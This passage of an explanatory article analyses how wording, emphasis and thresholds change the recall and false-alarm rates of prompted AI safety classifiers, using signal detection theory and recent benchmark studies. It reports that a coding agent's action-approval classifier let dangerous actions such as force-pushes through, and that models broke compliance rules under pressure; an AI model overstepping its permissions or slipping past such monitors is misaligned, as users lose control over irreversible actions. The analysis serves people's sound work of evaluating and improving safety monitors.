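# How Changes to the Prompt Affect AI Safety Classifiers: Stronger Rules, Hard Examples and Testing

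## What a prompted safety classifier is and how its errors are measured

A safety classifier is a program that sorts content or actions by whether a set of rules allows them. Online platforms run classifiers on posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the chatbot's replies. Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have begun to run them on each action before it takes effect. A prompted classifier is a language model that sorts by following written instructions, without retraining for the task. These instructions, called the policy prompt, state what counts as a violation and how to format the answer.

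Anyone who can write can change how a prompted classifier behaves. When it lets a violation through or blocks something harmless, people usually edit the prompt. They restate the rule more forcefully, add text on what the rule covers and excludes, or add worked examples of the cases the classifier got wrong. Each of these edits changes which cases it gets wrong, mostly among boundary cases, which lie close to the line between violation and non-violation. If the classifier catches more violations after an edit, it may have become better at telling harmful content from harmless content, or it may just be more likely to flag any content. Much prompt editing goes wrong because people try to tell which of these happened from the raw catch rate alone, which isn't enough information.

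### Trained classifiers and prompted ones

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the older way to build a safety classifier. People collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a policy, and train a model on them. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the policy changes, someone must retrain the classifier.

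A prompted classifier receives the policy with each case, so an edit to the policy takes effect on the next one. This suits new or changing harms, and platforms with too few samples to train a classifier. However, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still be more accurate than its own prompted classifier, which is also slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find content that touches a domain such as biology or self-harm, then uses a larger reasoning model to apply the detailed policy to that content.

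A trained classifier's decision boundary is fixed in its weights until the next training run, while a prompted classifier's boundary depends on both the policy text and what the model learned earlier about words like "harassment" or "promotion". If the policy doesn't define such a word, the model relies on its earlier training, and the policy writer may not know how it interprets the word.

### The kinds in use in 2026

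The simplest prompted classifier is a general-purpose chat model given an instruction to classify content. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, included two such classifiers. They were OpenAI's open-weight general-purpose models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, each given a short instruction to decide whether a safety filter should block the user's content.

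Other models are specially trained to apply a policy that the user supplies. The best documented is gpt-oss-safeguard, a further-trained version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released as a research preview on 29 October 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download and modify it. It takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict and its reasoning. The approach came from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. IBM's Granite Guardian also lets users supply judging criteria when they run it.

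Many older safety models instead have a built-in list of what counts as unsafe, though the two types can be hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI's documentation lists Google's ShieldGemma among the models with built-in definitions, but Artificial Analysis wrote its own guideline, gave it to ShieldGemma and tested the model as one that takes a policy. Anyone choosing a model would do better to test whether it follows a new policy than to rely on its category.

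*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines decision models by their inputs and outputs. The caller sends a description of the case (the "state") and one or more questions, each with a closed list of possible answers. The model returns a probability for every listed answer, usually in a single pass, and writes no text. The caller sets the possible answers with each request, whereas an ordinary trained classifier has its labels fixed in advance. TypeSafe AI released the first commercial decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. It offers three types of decision: a choice among options, a score, and a yes/no probability (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). Cloudflare's Clef, OpenAI's Decisions API and Microsoft-Decision-1 followed within weeks (Beno, 2026, *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*). Microsoft built its model for uses including classification and verification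 (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

Decision models have drawn interest because they are fast and cheap. TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and charges $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which makes it feasible to check every action an agent takes. Beno used such models this way, scoring a coding agent's actions against 28 rules. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release and found no independent accuracy advantage in the new interface over an older technique, which reads off the probability that an ordinary language model gives to each label. A decision model does give a number for every case, which makes its errors easier to study than those of a model that answers only yes or no.

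### The four parts of a policy prompt

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, an organisation that builds open-source tools for online safety, recommends a policy prompt in four parts. The instruction states what the model must do and how it must answer. The definitions explain key terms. The criteria describe what violates the policy and, separately, what does not. The examples are short labelled cases near the line, from both sides of it. A rule against advertising on a gardening forum might look like this:

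```
INSTRUCTION
Decide whether the post breaks the forum's advertising rule.
Answer with one character: 1 if it does, 0 if it does not.

A post counts as advertising if it offers goods or services from which its author stands to earn money. It counts as requested if another member asked for a seller in the same thread.

Under the criteria, advertising that no member requested is a violation (1). Advertising that a member requested, a tip from a customer who earns nothing by it, and an offer of free plants are all safe (0).

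EXAMPLES
"Spring sale at my nursery, 20% off all roses." -> 1
"The nursery on Mill Lane had healthy roses last week." -> 0
"You asked who sells bare-root pears. I do, message me." -> 0
"Lovely photos! My shop stocks that feeder, link in profile." -> 1
```

The two middle examples are hard negatives, which are harmless cases that look like violations. The last example is a violation phrased as a compliment. A prompt's shot count is the number of labelled examples it contains. This prompt has four, and OpenAI suggests four to six. In its guide, OpenAI also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends providing a route to human review where the policy leaves real ambiguity. Its advice on policy length depends on how reliably models apply long policies.

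Even this short example prompt leaves many cases unclear. A member who sells surplus seedlings at cost may make no profit, so it is unclear whether the post is an offer "from which its author stands to earn money". A post that gives away a plant and mentions the giver's shop in passing meets a safe criterion and arguably a violating one. Most arguments about whether a prompt works are about cases like these, and these are the cases people try to fix when they edit it.

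### Counting the errors

Measuring a classifier's errors requires a set of cases with trusted labels. Each case falls into one of four groups: violating cases the classifier flags (catches), violating cases it lets through (misses), harmless cases it flags (false alarms), and harmless cases it lets through.

Recall is the share of violating cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Some evaluators report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that violate the policy, so it tells a human reviewer how much of a queue of flags will be real violations.

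Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one kind of case only, so neither depends directly on how common violations are. Precision does. If b is the base rate, the share of all cases that violate the policy, then

precision = b × recall ÷ [b × recall + (1 − b) × false-positive rate].

When violations are rare, there are so many harmless cases that even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than correct flags. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is then nearly useless. If 1% of messages violate the policy, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

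Two summary measures combine both kinds of error. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and, like precision, depends on the base rate. Youden's J is recall minus the false-positive rate. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a classifier that flags harmless and violating cases at the same rate. Beno uses J because it does not depend directly on the share of violations in the test set.

When one classifier applies many rules at once, the false-positive rate for each rule understates how often harmless actions are interrupted. Beno therefore also reports an unnecessary interruption rate, the share of harmless actions on which at least one blocking or asking rule fires. If 23 rules each misfired independently on 1% of harmless actions, about 21% of harmless actions would set off at least one rule. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes between two runs or two prompts.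 It shows how much of a difference between two prompts could be noise, but it is not an error rate, since a verdict may flip from wrong to right. Jev does not always give identical answers to identical requests. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, 4 of 510 labels changed on an exact repeat.

All these figures depend on a threshold, the score at or above which a case is flagged. In a decision model the threshold is a number in the surrounding code, often 0.5, which anyone can lower to catch more violations or raise to flag fewer cases. The best threshold is not necessarily 0.5. That value would have some natural meaning if the probabilities were well calibrated, so that about half of the cases scored at 0.5 were violations, but Jev's often are not. In a study of crash reports that Tang and Zheng cite, Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of cases had the property in question, while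 human coders found it in 2.7%. Jev also reports probabilities to only two decimals and never returned a zero in that study, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold finely when violations are rarer than one in a hundred.

A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 has no threshold to adjust, so its owner can make it flag content more or less readily only by changing the prompt.

### Strictness and separation

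A classifier's recall and false-positive rate both depend on its strictness and its separation. Strictness is how readily the classifier flags a case, regardless of how well it can tell cases apart. Separation is how well it distinguishes violating cases from harmless ones at any level of strictness. Psychologists had to disentangle the same two factors decades ago in hearing experiments, where a listener who reports more faint tones may have better hearing or may simply say "yes" more often. They used signal detection theory, which applies directly to classifiers. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

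The theory assumes that each case produces a single internal value, which for a safety classifier would be how much the case looks like a violation. Violating cases have higher values on average than non-violating ones, but the two groups overlap. The classifier flags a case when its value exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion makes the classifier catch more violations but also produce more false alarms, and raising it reduces both. The classifier can catch more violations with fewer false alarms only if the two groups overlap less.

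Stanislaw and Todorov give a courtroom example that is close to the case of a policy prompt. Different jury instructions on the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Two formulas recover the two quantities from the observed rates:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

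Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the separation between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. A d′ of 0 means the classifier cannot tell the groups apart.

The second measure, c, gives strictness. It is 0 when the classifier misses violations exactly as often as it wrongly flags harmless cases. A positive c means that it leans towards letting things through, a negative c that it leans towards flagging, so a lower c is a stricter classifier. (Psychologists call a low criterion "liberal", because it is liberal with the answer "yes", which is confusing when the "yes" means that a post comes down. Some authors also drop the minus sign, which reverses the whole scale.)

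The formulas measure strictness and separation independently only if the inner quantity follows a normal distribution in both groups, with the same spread in each. If either assumption fails, d′ can change with strictness even though the overlap between the groups stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing these assumptions requires graded answers rather than yes/no verdicts, because each grade can serve as a separate cut-off with its own pair of rates. A decision model's probabilities are graded answers, so an analyst can use them to plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold (the ROC curve) and measure the area under the curve. That area equals the chance that a randomly chosen violating case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it does not depend on which threshold is used.

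The assumption that scores for harmless messages follow a single bell curve may not hold in content moderation, because most harmless messages are far from the line between harmless and harmful, while a small cluster of hard negatives is very close to it. d′ also depends on the cases tested, so the same model with the same prompt will have a much lower d′ on a test set full of hard negatives than on everyday traffic.

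In a small test set, a classifier can catch every violation. Recall is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. The most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, changes only the extreme rates. In a group of n cases, a rate of 1 becomes (n − 0.5) ÷ n and a rate of 0 becomes 0.5 ÷ n. They note that the loglinear correction may work better. It adds 0.5 to the number of catches and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases in each group. Fifty catches out of fifty then count as 50.5 out of 51, or 99.0%.

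### One edit, worked through

Suppose 1% of 100,000 messages violate the policy, which makes 1,000 violations and 99,000 harmless messages. With its first prompt, the classifier has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. After someone edits the prompt, recall rises to 95% and the false-positive rate rises to 4%.

| Measure | First prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
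| False alarms, of 99,000 harmless messages | 1,980 | 3,960 |
| Precision | 31% | 19% |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Separation, d′ | 3.34 | 3.40 |
| Strictness, c (lower is stricter) | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The edit leads to 50 more catches and 1,980 more false alarms, or roughly 40 false alarms for each extra catch. The share of flags that are correct falls from nearly one in three to less than one in five.

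Separation barely changes. If d′ had stayed the same while the false-positive rate rose to 4%, recall would still have reached about 94.3%, so greater strictness alone accounts for about 43 of the 50 additional catches. The remaining seven may not reflect better separation either, because with only 1,000 violations, chance variation in each d′ is about as large as the difference between them. And if the harmless messages were spread about 20% more widely than the violating ones, both prompts would lie on the same ROC curve, and separation would not have improved at all.

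The stricter prompt is the better choice if a missed violation is more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for child-safety filters, but it isn't for a gardening forum. However, the owner of a decision model could have got nearly the same result by lowering the threshold instead of editing the prompt. An edit that changes only strictness is hard to justify when a threshold is available, because a threshold is easier to adjust in small steps and to reverse.

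Youden's J rises from 0.88 to 0.91, but that rise alone doesn't show that the edit improved the classifier's judgement. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, mixes sensitivity with bias. Under the theory's assumptions, J at any fixed d′ is highest where c equals 0. The first prompt's c is 0.39, on the lenient side, so making the classifier stricter without changing d′ raises J until c reaches 0. If d′ had stayed at its old value, the move to a 4% false-positive rate would still have raised J from 0.88 to 0.90.

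J also gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives, although in this traffic the first is 10 messages and the second is 990. J ignores the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing test sets but a poor guide to what reviewers will face.

F1 drops sharply here, which looks like the sounder result, but on an artificial test set F1 can misleadingly make the same edit look like an improvement. XSTest, one of the collections in the comparison by Artificial Analysis, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many with words that people associate with unsafe requests. If the two classifier prompts in the example kept their recall and false-positive rates on that mix, the edit would raise F1 from about 0.94 to 0.95. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot traffic with roughly 7% toxic prompts, it would lower F1 from 0.83 to 0.77. The effect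 on F1 differs across these calculations only because the share of violations differs.

Averages over a whole collection can also hide errors on boundary cases. The first prompt's 1,980 false alarms might be scattered across ordinary messages, or almost all of them might come from 2,500 hard negatives. In the second case, the classifier gets about four in five of the hard negatives wrong while its overall false-positive rate stays at 2%. Evaluators can tell which is true only by labeling the boundary cases and counting them separately.

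### Whether the two come apart in language models

Signal detection theory describes human observers fairly well, and the nearest evidence on whether it also fits language models comes from chatbots that refuse requests. Refusing requests is a different task from labelling content, but the arithmetic is the same, because refusing an unsafe request counts as a catch and refusing a safe one counts as a false alarm. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in every model.

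Separation also changed, but less and without a consistent pattern. Partial eta squared measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variation not explained by other factors a given factor accounts for. For the prompt family, it was 0.29 for strictness and 0.08 for separation. For the choice of model, it was 0.91 for separation. This suggests that the choice of model is the first thing to consider when a classifier needs to tell cases apart. The three proprietary models in the study were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result comes mainly from the ten open-weight models, which were tested on 850.

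*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions about texts, reports that attempts to bias the answers mainly shifted the criterion, as the theory requires, but also changed d′ by too much to ignore. It concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. A threshold tuned under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another.

The same study also varied the share of texts that the prompt said to expect in a category. Raising that share from 20% to 80% would shift the log-odds of an ideal judge's answer by ln 16, about 2.77, for every text. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, while the instruction-trained versions of two of the models shifted by more than that amount. So a line such as "violations are rare" in a policy prompt may well change how strict a classifier is, but the size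 of the change can only be found by measuring it.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Across 168,000 trials with three models on factual questions, changing the temperature shifted both the criterion (c) and sensitivity (d′). Cacioli had anticipated that this might happen because temperature alters the answer as well as the confidence attached to it. Editing a policy prompt could plausibly do the same, since it changes the text from which the model works out its verdict. We therefore can't assume that a more emphatic rule changes only c or that a clearer definition changes only d′. Both measures need to be computed on the same cases before and after the edit.

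## How much verdicts change when only the phrasing changes

A classifier's verdicts can change even when the meaning of its prompt doesn't. The same prompt can produce different verdicts on the same case in two runs, and so can two prompts that state the same policy in different words. Verdicts can also change because the company hosting the model has altered it without telling customers. Anyone who doesn't measure this variation may credit an edit with an improvement that rerunning or rewording the original prompt would also have produced.

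### Repeated runs of one prompt

Most language models choose each word partly at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much this randomness affects two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, when they judge the quality of answers. Each model compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the model's own majority choice for that question. Pairs of runs disagree more often, about 24% of the time on a question where the model goes against its majority choice 14% of the time.

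The reversals came mostly from a minority of questions. Each model had eight questions on which more than 20% of runs differed from the majority verdict. All 50 runs gave the same verdict on eight questions for one model and ten for the other. Yagubyan deliberately picked answers close in quality, so pairs with a clear winner would probably produce fewer reversals. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first, so some of the reversals may reflect order rather than chance.

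Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, cut the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still split 50/50. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to how hosted models run, because rounding and the grouping of requests can change the result when two options are almost equally probable.

The decision model Jev seems to vary much less. As mentioned earlier, 4 of 510 labels changed. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) also included a very small check that repeated eight test requests to Jev. No choice changed, and no probability moved by more than 0.02. A change that small can alter a verdict only when the score is already very close to the threshold. However, Beno did see some drift between runs in the 28-rule experiment.

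### Silent changes in a hosted model

A version number protects a customer only if the company changes it every time it changes the model. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) therefore added their own check to *Typedbench*, a benchmark for decision models. At the start of each session with Jev, they ran the same 200 items and compared the answers with those from the last accepted run. If the answers had drifted, they would not have combined results from before and after. The check covered 1,100 answers and found no drift, but Jev had been on sale for less than a month, so this is weak evidence of how stable a hosted model is over a year.

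A check of this size can also miss small changes. If an update altered the verdict on 0.5% of cases, a random set of 200 would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. The choice of items matters too, because an update could change the verdicts on many boundary cases without changing any on easy cases.

### One rule in six wordings

The main evidence on rewording comes from the same benchmark. A program builds each item from a template tagged with the facts that decide its label, then computes the label from a written rule, so disagreement among human labelers can't explain an error. Because the program generates new items, they are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data.

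One question is what priority, from 0 to 4, a customer-support ticket should get. The ticket starts with 0 points if the customer only asks a question or gives feedback, 1 if the customer wants something done, and 2 if the customer can't use the product or money is at stake. It gets another point if the customer is angry and another if the customer is on a gold or enterprise plan, up to a maximum of 4. For example, if an angry enterprise customer can still log in but wants a new email address on the account, the ticket gets a 3.

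Before the tests, Sharma and colleagues wrote an original wording of this question and five paraphrases, then gave all six to each model. Jev's accuracy on the same 500 tickets ranged from 70.8% (354 correct) under the worst wording to 94.6% (473 correct) under the best, with a median of 87.4%. Because the tickets were identical each time, chance in selecting them can't explain the gap.

The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy of Jev and two other models across the non-adversarial wordings. Kev-9B is an open-weight decision model. Gemma 4 31B is a general language model that had to choose among option letters.

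| Question | Jev | Kev-9B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket priority, five levels | 70.8–94.6% | 47.6–66.0% | 64.0–71.0% |
| Urgency of an email, four levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether an email is phishing | 98.4–99.8% | 68.4–75.6% | 96.0–99.8% |
| Type of attack, five options | 98.4–100% | 78.6–95.0% | 90.2–95.8% |

Jev's answers were stable across wordings on every question except priority. Most of the stable questions have a cue in the text, such as a deadline within 24 hours, while priority requires the model to combine three facts under a rule. Jev handled the points for anger and plan correctly. Its errors were all one level off, and it tended to overrate requests that involved neither money nor a locked-out customer. This tendency looks more like a misplaced cut-off than an inability to tell tickets apart, so rewording may mainly shift the cut-off. The benchmark reports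 only accuracy for each wording, which isn't enough to confirm this.

Suppose a team adds a clarifying sentence to the priority rule and Jev's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. A paired significance test would probably find a real difference between those two prompts, but it can't show whether the new content or the new phrasing caused it. Restatements with no new content produced a 24-point range across only six wordings, and trying more wordings could widen that range but not narrow it.

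It is less clear how far these figures apply to safety rules. The benchmark includes safety questions, and Jev correctly decided whether to block a message in all 300 cases, but Sharma and colleagues used only one wording for those questions. Phishing is the closest subject for which they tested different wordings, and Jev's results there barely changed.

Other wordings were intended to mislead. One stated the priority rule but added that most tickets are routine, so 1 is the typical answer. Another left out the definitions of the two lowest urgency levels, and a third replaced the definitions with bare labels such as "routine". These wordings lowered Jev's accuracy on priority further, but they are a poor measure of background variation because each changes the information in the prompt as well as its phrasing.

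It can be hard to tell whether two wordings mean the same thing. When the phishing question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?", Jev's accuracy fell by 23 points. The benchmark counts this as a negated form of the original question, but a careful person might answer no even for an email that later turns out to be real. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable answers to a different question.

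DistilBERT, a small classifier trained on items from the same generators, got every ticket and email question right. The question isn't part of its input, so rewording can't affect it. The result shows that the texts contain enough information for a perfect score, and that sensitivity to phrasing comes with the ability to take a policy from a prompt.

### Paraphrased prompts for safety judges

A safety judge is a prompted classifier that labels an AI model's responses as harmful or not. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. The prompts followed four designs, which differed in whether the judge had to examine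 each claim separately and whether the prompt told it to act as an expert. Each design had three independently worded versions.

The judge flagged 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Most of that gap came from phrasing alone, since prompts with the same design but different wording differed by up to 20.1 percentage points. Averaged over the six models, the largest gap was 10.8 points between prompts of the same design and 13.4 points across all 12 prompts. Having the judge examine claims separately changed the flag rate by only about three points.

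In all four designs, the third version flagged the most responses overall. In the expert persona design, for example, the third version called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the first called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang suggests that such phrases make the judge more or less strict. That fits the pattern, but the study had no human labels, so nobody can compute recall or the false-positive rate for any of the prompts, and the strictest prompt may have been the most or the least accurate.

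Rephrasing the prompt mainly changed verdicts on copyright responses. The share of these that the judge flagged varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so this variation moved the overall flagged rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from roughly 6% to 18%. It's debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm, and one would expect phrasing to matter in such borderline cases. The judge flagged no harassment responses under any prompt, so the test couldn't have shown it becoming more lenient in that category.

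Changing a verb in the policy can reverse a verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an AI agent that tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms of service. Claude Haiku labelled this unsafe when the policy said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from". The study suggests that the judge has memorised policy templates in which certain verbs go with certain verdicts, but a case like this is weak evidence for that explanation.

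The same study separates unreasonable flips like this one from explainable ones. In its example of an explainable flip, GPT-5.4-mini labelled help with a borderline marketing email unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one. The study doesn't count this as a failure, because the policy's meaning had changed and the verdict moved in the right direction. A raw flip rate counts both kinds, so it measures background variation only when the two prompts mean the same thing.

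Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about their own judge, describing its behaviour as consistent when they paraphrased its prompt. The judge was GPT-4o, which they used to score responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful) while building training data. Scores from the two prompts had a correlation of 0.91 when the judge scored only a model's final response, 0.67 when it scored the reasoning and response together, and 0.58 when it scored the reasoning alone. However, a correlation of 0.67 means that one set of scores accounts for less than half of the variance in the other. Correlation also doesn't detect uniform shifts. If the paraphrase had added 0.2 to every score, the correlation would be perfect, but every response that had scored between 0.3 and 0.5 would now be at or above a threshold of 0.5.

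Yagubyan also compared two prompt templates with the same meaning, using ten questions, two judges and 20 runs for each combination. The majority answer changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons, or 25%. The experiment is small and concerns answer quality rather than safety. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than phrasing. Some of the five changes may be noise between runs, because a judge that is almost evenly split could produce different majorities in two batches of 20 runs with the same template.

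### The wording of a single option

A prompt that lists several categories of violation also needs an option for content that fits none of them. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* found, on ordinary classification tasks, that the wording of that option can change how often a model chooses it. In one task, three models had to name the emotion in a text, sometimes from a list that left out the right one. The original option read "None of the listed options correctly describes this text", and the new one said that none of the listed emotions best described the emotion in the text.

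With the new wording, Laya, an open-weight decision model, correctly chose "none" 25 percentage points more often when the right emotion was missing, and wrongly chose it no more often when the right emotion was there. This suggests that Laya got better at telling the two cases apart, rather than just choosing "none" more often in both, but the comparison used only 20 texts. The gain amounts to five texts, and the 95% interval for the change in wrong rejections runs from −15 to +15 points. Jev and Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, detected missing emotions exactly as often as before.

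Qwen's detection did depend on the names of the other options. Replacing the category names with neutral identifiers such as "option_003", while keeping the descriptions, lowered the rate at which Qwen detected a missing answer by 20 points on news topics and about 31 points on encyclopedia entries. A team that finds that one kind of rewording doesn't affect its model therefore can't assume that other kinds won't, or that another model will behave the same way.

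### The answer-matching objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Some programs search the text for a fixed pattern, and others compare the model's probabilities for each option without using the text it writes. If a new prompt changes how the model phrases its answers, measured accuracy can fall sharply even though the answers are as good as before.

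One study tested seven models on six sets of questions with known answers, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model compared each answer with the correct one, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. On mathematics problems, accuracy was stable under both methods, and the usual scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

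The objection applies to any classifier whose owner extracts the verdict from free text. It may also apply to *Typedbench*, where Sharma and colleagues read the answers of two general models from the probabilities of the option letters. One of the two, Qwen3.5-9B, ranged from 33.2% to 58.4% on ticket priority, and reading the answers this way could account for some of that range.

Scoring errors can't explain Jev's 24 points in the same way, because Jev writes no text for a scoring program to misread. Zhang's judge wrote text but had to put one of two fixed labels in a set field. It failed 4.6% of the time, and Zhang's main conclusions held under other ways of treating those failures. Both studies also asked models to apply a written rule, while Hua and colleagues asked mostly for facts and solutions that don't depend on how someone words a policy.

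The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* also found that individual answers varied more than the steady averages suggest. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set, with each question asked using all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Average accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Two wordings of a content moderation policy could likewise have the same overall accuracy but lead a platform to remove different people's posts.

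## Making a rule more emphatic

When a prompted classifier lets a violation through, the quickest fix is to state the rule more forcefully. People put the verb in capitals, add "must" or "never", repeat the rule, describe the damage a miss would do, or end with "when in doubt, flag". All of this is emphasis, which restates a rule with more force but doesn't change what it covers. Specification adds text on what the rule covers and what it leaves out. Here is the gardening forum's advertising rule in a plain, an emphatic and a specified form:

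```
PLAIN
Flag posts that advertise.

EMPHATIC
You MUST flag posts that advertise. NEVER let one through. Advertising is ruining this forum and members are leaving because of it. When in doubt, flag.

SPECIFIED
Flag posts that advertise. A post advertises if its author would earn money from the offer. Customers' tips and offers of free plants are not advertising.
```

The emphatic and specified forms of the rule have 26 words each, but only the specified one helps classify the post "The nursery on Mill Lane had healthy roses last week". If the writer is a customer, the specified rule determines the verdict. The emphatic rule adds nothing about customers, so if it changes the verdict at all, it will probably change it to a flag.

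Some emphatic phrases do carry information. If the prompt states that misses have serious consequences, the classifier has good reason to flag more. "When in doubt, flag" is a direct instruction to be stricter. Both are reasonable if the owner wants a stricter classifier and has no threshold to adjust, but they are a poor choice for making it better at telling advertising from friendly advice.

### The argument for emphasis

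People rarely write this argument out, but it seems to go like this:

1. The classifier misses violations because it gives the rule too little weight.
2. Forceful wording raises the rule's weight.
3. The extra weight changes verdicts only on true violations, because a harmless post doesn't break the rule however important the rule is.

If all of this were true, emphasis would raise recall without adding false alarms. The claim about harmless posts matters most, because without it we could at most expect emphasis to increase both correct flags and false alarms.

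### Why classifiers miss violations

Models sometimes give rules too little weight. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested how 12 models behaved when employees pressed them to break compliance rules, for example by claiming urgency or by calling the violation a small pilot. Adding an explicit compliance mandate to the system prompt raised compliance in every model, which suggests that the employee's pressure had been outweighing the rule. A classifier's situation is different because it only has to label a case, and nobody is waiting for its help.

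One classifier in use missed dangerous actions for a different reason. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a prompted classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that the classifier let through. In most cases, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a code repository. A more emphatic rule against force-pushing would address the recognition of danger, which the classifier already had right. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

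A team can check why a classifier misses violations by testing it on some blatant ones. If it misses those too, it may be neglecting the rule, and emphasis might help. If it catches every blatant case and misses only boundary cases, the problem is more likely where it draws the line.

### Whether force adds weight

Capitals attract a model's attention, at least to single words. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) found that capitalising a target word in ordinary sentences increased both the attention the model gave it (the internal weighting of one part of a text against another) and the model's score for picking it out as the focus. That score was about 93% under two of the three patterns that capitalised the word and 35% under the third, compared with 11% to 13% when the whole sentence had uniform case. Capitals therefore seem to work by contrast with the surrounding text, so a policy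 prompt with every rule in capitals would probably lose most of the effect.

However, a model can notice a word without applying the rule. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared six logically related forms of an instruction that required an exact count, which a program could check. The form with "never" did worse than the plain positive instruction and fell in the same middle range as an ordinary negative. One of the two forms with "avoid" did worst, 20.5 percentage points below the positive form, while the other nearly matched the positive form. So the strength of the prohibition doesn't predict compliance well. A follow-up with nine models found that making the positive instruction longer lowered compliance by 6.7 points and that moving its target later lowered it by 18.2. Emphatic edits often change length and position as well as force, so a team could easily attribute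 a result to the wrong change.

The compliance mandates described above raised compliance in all 12 models, but the gains differed about tenfold between models. GLM's compliance never exceeded 36% under any pressure tactic, with or without a mandate. In eight models, a claim of urgency still lowered compliance even with a mandate. The mandates also warned against manipulation, so they added content as well as emphasis. Strong instructions can therefore give a rule more weight, but how much more has to be tested on each model.

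### What happens to harmless cases

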